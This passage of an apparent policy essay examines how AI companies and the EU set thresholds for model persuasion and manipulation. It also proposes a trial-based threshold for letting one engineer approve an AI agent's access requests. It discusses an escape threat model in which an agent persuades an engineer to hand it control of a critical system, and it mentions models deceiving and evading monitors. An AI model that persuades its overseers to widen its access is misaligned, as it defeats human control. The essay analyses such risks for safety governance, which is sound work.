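A company or government can also set a threshold now by deciding what it will do if a model later gets a particular test result. The threshold needs a measurement, a level and a consequence. Nobody has to estimate when a model will reach the level, and the people who set it don't yet have a finished product they want to sell.

Thresholds can affect what companies do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set a Critical level for cybersecurity, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model had met this level and required stronger safeguards. The 2023 version of the level required a model to find such flaws "across all software projects". The newer wording is easier to meet, so revising a threshold can make a company more cautious as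 well as less.

A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, as OpenAI acknowledges in its framework, so a threshold also needs a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches the level of concern.

Persuasion is a hard case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four risk levels for it, which the company admitted were speculative. A model's risk level after safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with it.

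| Level | What the model's content could match or achieve | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | OpenAI may release the model |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | OpenAI may release the model |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Convincing almost anyone to act against their natural interest | OpenAI must stop developing it |

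The Critical level is close to irresistible persuasion, which would be very difficult to test ethically. The High level is vague. AI systems have since out-persuaded elite debaters, which puts them above Medium on that task, but nobody knows how many points a country-wide change agent would shift opinion, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same experiment shows that a model has reached High.

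### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Since then, it has tracked a category only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the ability. The threat model must involve severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be impossible with older tools at the same scale or cost, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

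OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, without explaining which ones it fails. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It addresses these problems with rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This reasoning suits a slow influence campaign, which voters and journalists might notice and correct. It is less convincing when an engineer is persuaded to give an AI control of a critical system, since the harm could be sudden and hard to reverse.

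The framework still partly covers persuasion of this sort. OpenAI continues to study "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its definition includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) where a plan needs it, but persuasion has no threshold of its own there.

Some critics objected to the change. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue rather than a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, opposed dropping it and noted that OpenAI had not even kept it as a research subject. He also thinks a company will fail if it defends only against dangers it can describe in detail. His criticism is fair when a company could investigate the missing detail. Taken further, it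 would require companies to defend against an unlimited number of mere possibilities.

### Google's threshold and the EU code

Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite approach, announcing a new threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations that included human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) later described a study that randomly assigned people to an AI or to a comparison condition without one. The researchers measured the model's propensity to manipulate as well as its efficacy, and varied whether the model was explicitly told to steer people.

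Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this level exploratory because the research is new. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, reasoning that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

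Both companies therefore consider how quickly harm could occur. OpenAI decided to track a category only if its harm could be immediate or irreparable, while Google kept the category and recommended less costly security.

Google's threshold would still fit the escape argument poorly, because Google classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, the framework requires Google to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not for internal use. But engineers who could widen a new model's access are likely to encounter it during internal use. Google's separate level for models that might undermine human control does cover high-risk internal use, but it depends on stealth and situational awareness, not persuasion.

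In the European Union, developers who follow the code of practice for AI must assess the risk of manipulation whether or not they think it meets their internal criteria. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code is voluntary, although the duties in the Act are not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must develop scenarios of how each could cause harm in the real world.

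The code seems to have brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published risk management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the code and a Californian law, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI estimates probability and severity and describes three tiers of ability for the other three risks, but it does neither for manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand, because many of the risks, such as influence campaigns, depend on how people use a model.

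That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts. It doesn't work well for persuading a gatekeeper, because a single conversation before release could be enough. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control cover deception and evading monitors, but they don't mention persuading staff. The company has also announced that it will revise its older framework, but its explanation in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers monitoring, alignment and security without mentioning persuasion.

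### A threshold for the gatekeeper

The software company could set a more specific threshold, such as allowing one engineer to approve the agent's requests only if a study puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of wrongful approvals below 1 per cent. As with refusals in the AI-box games, that would take about 300 independent trials with no failures. Fifty such trials would leave an upper bound of about 5.8 per cent, so the company would keep the second approver.

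If the company uses the upper bound, a lack of evidence counts in favour of caution, but only a modest and reversible form of it. The company also has a reason to pay for the study, since a good result would save the cost of the second approver. Critics of costly rules could accept this approach more easily than a ban, and people worried about escape would get evidence that nobody currently has. The result should expire when the company installs a new model, because the next agent may be more persuasive than the one the engineers refused.
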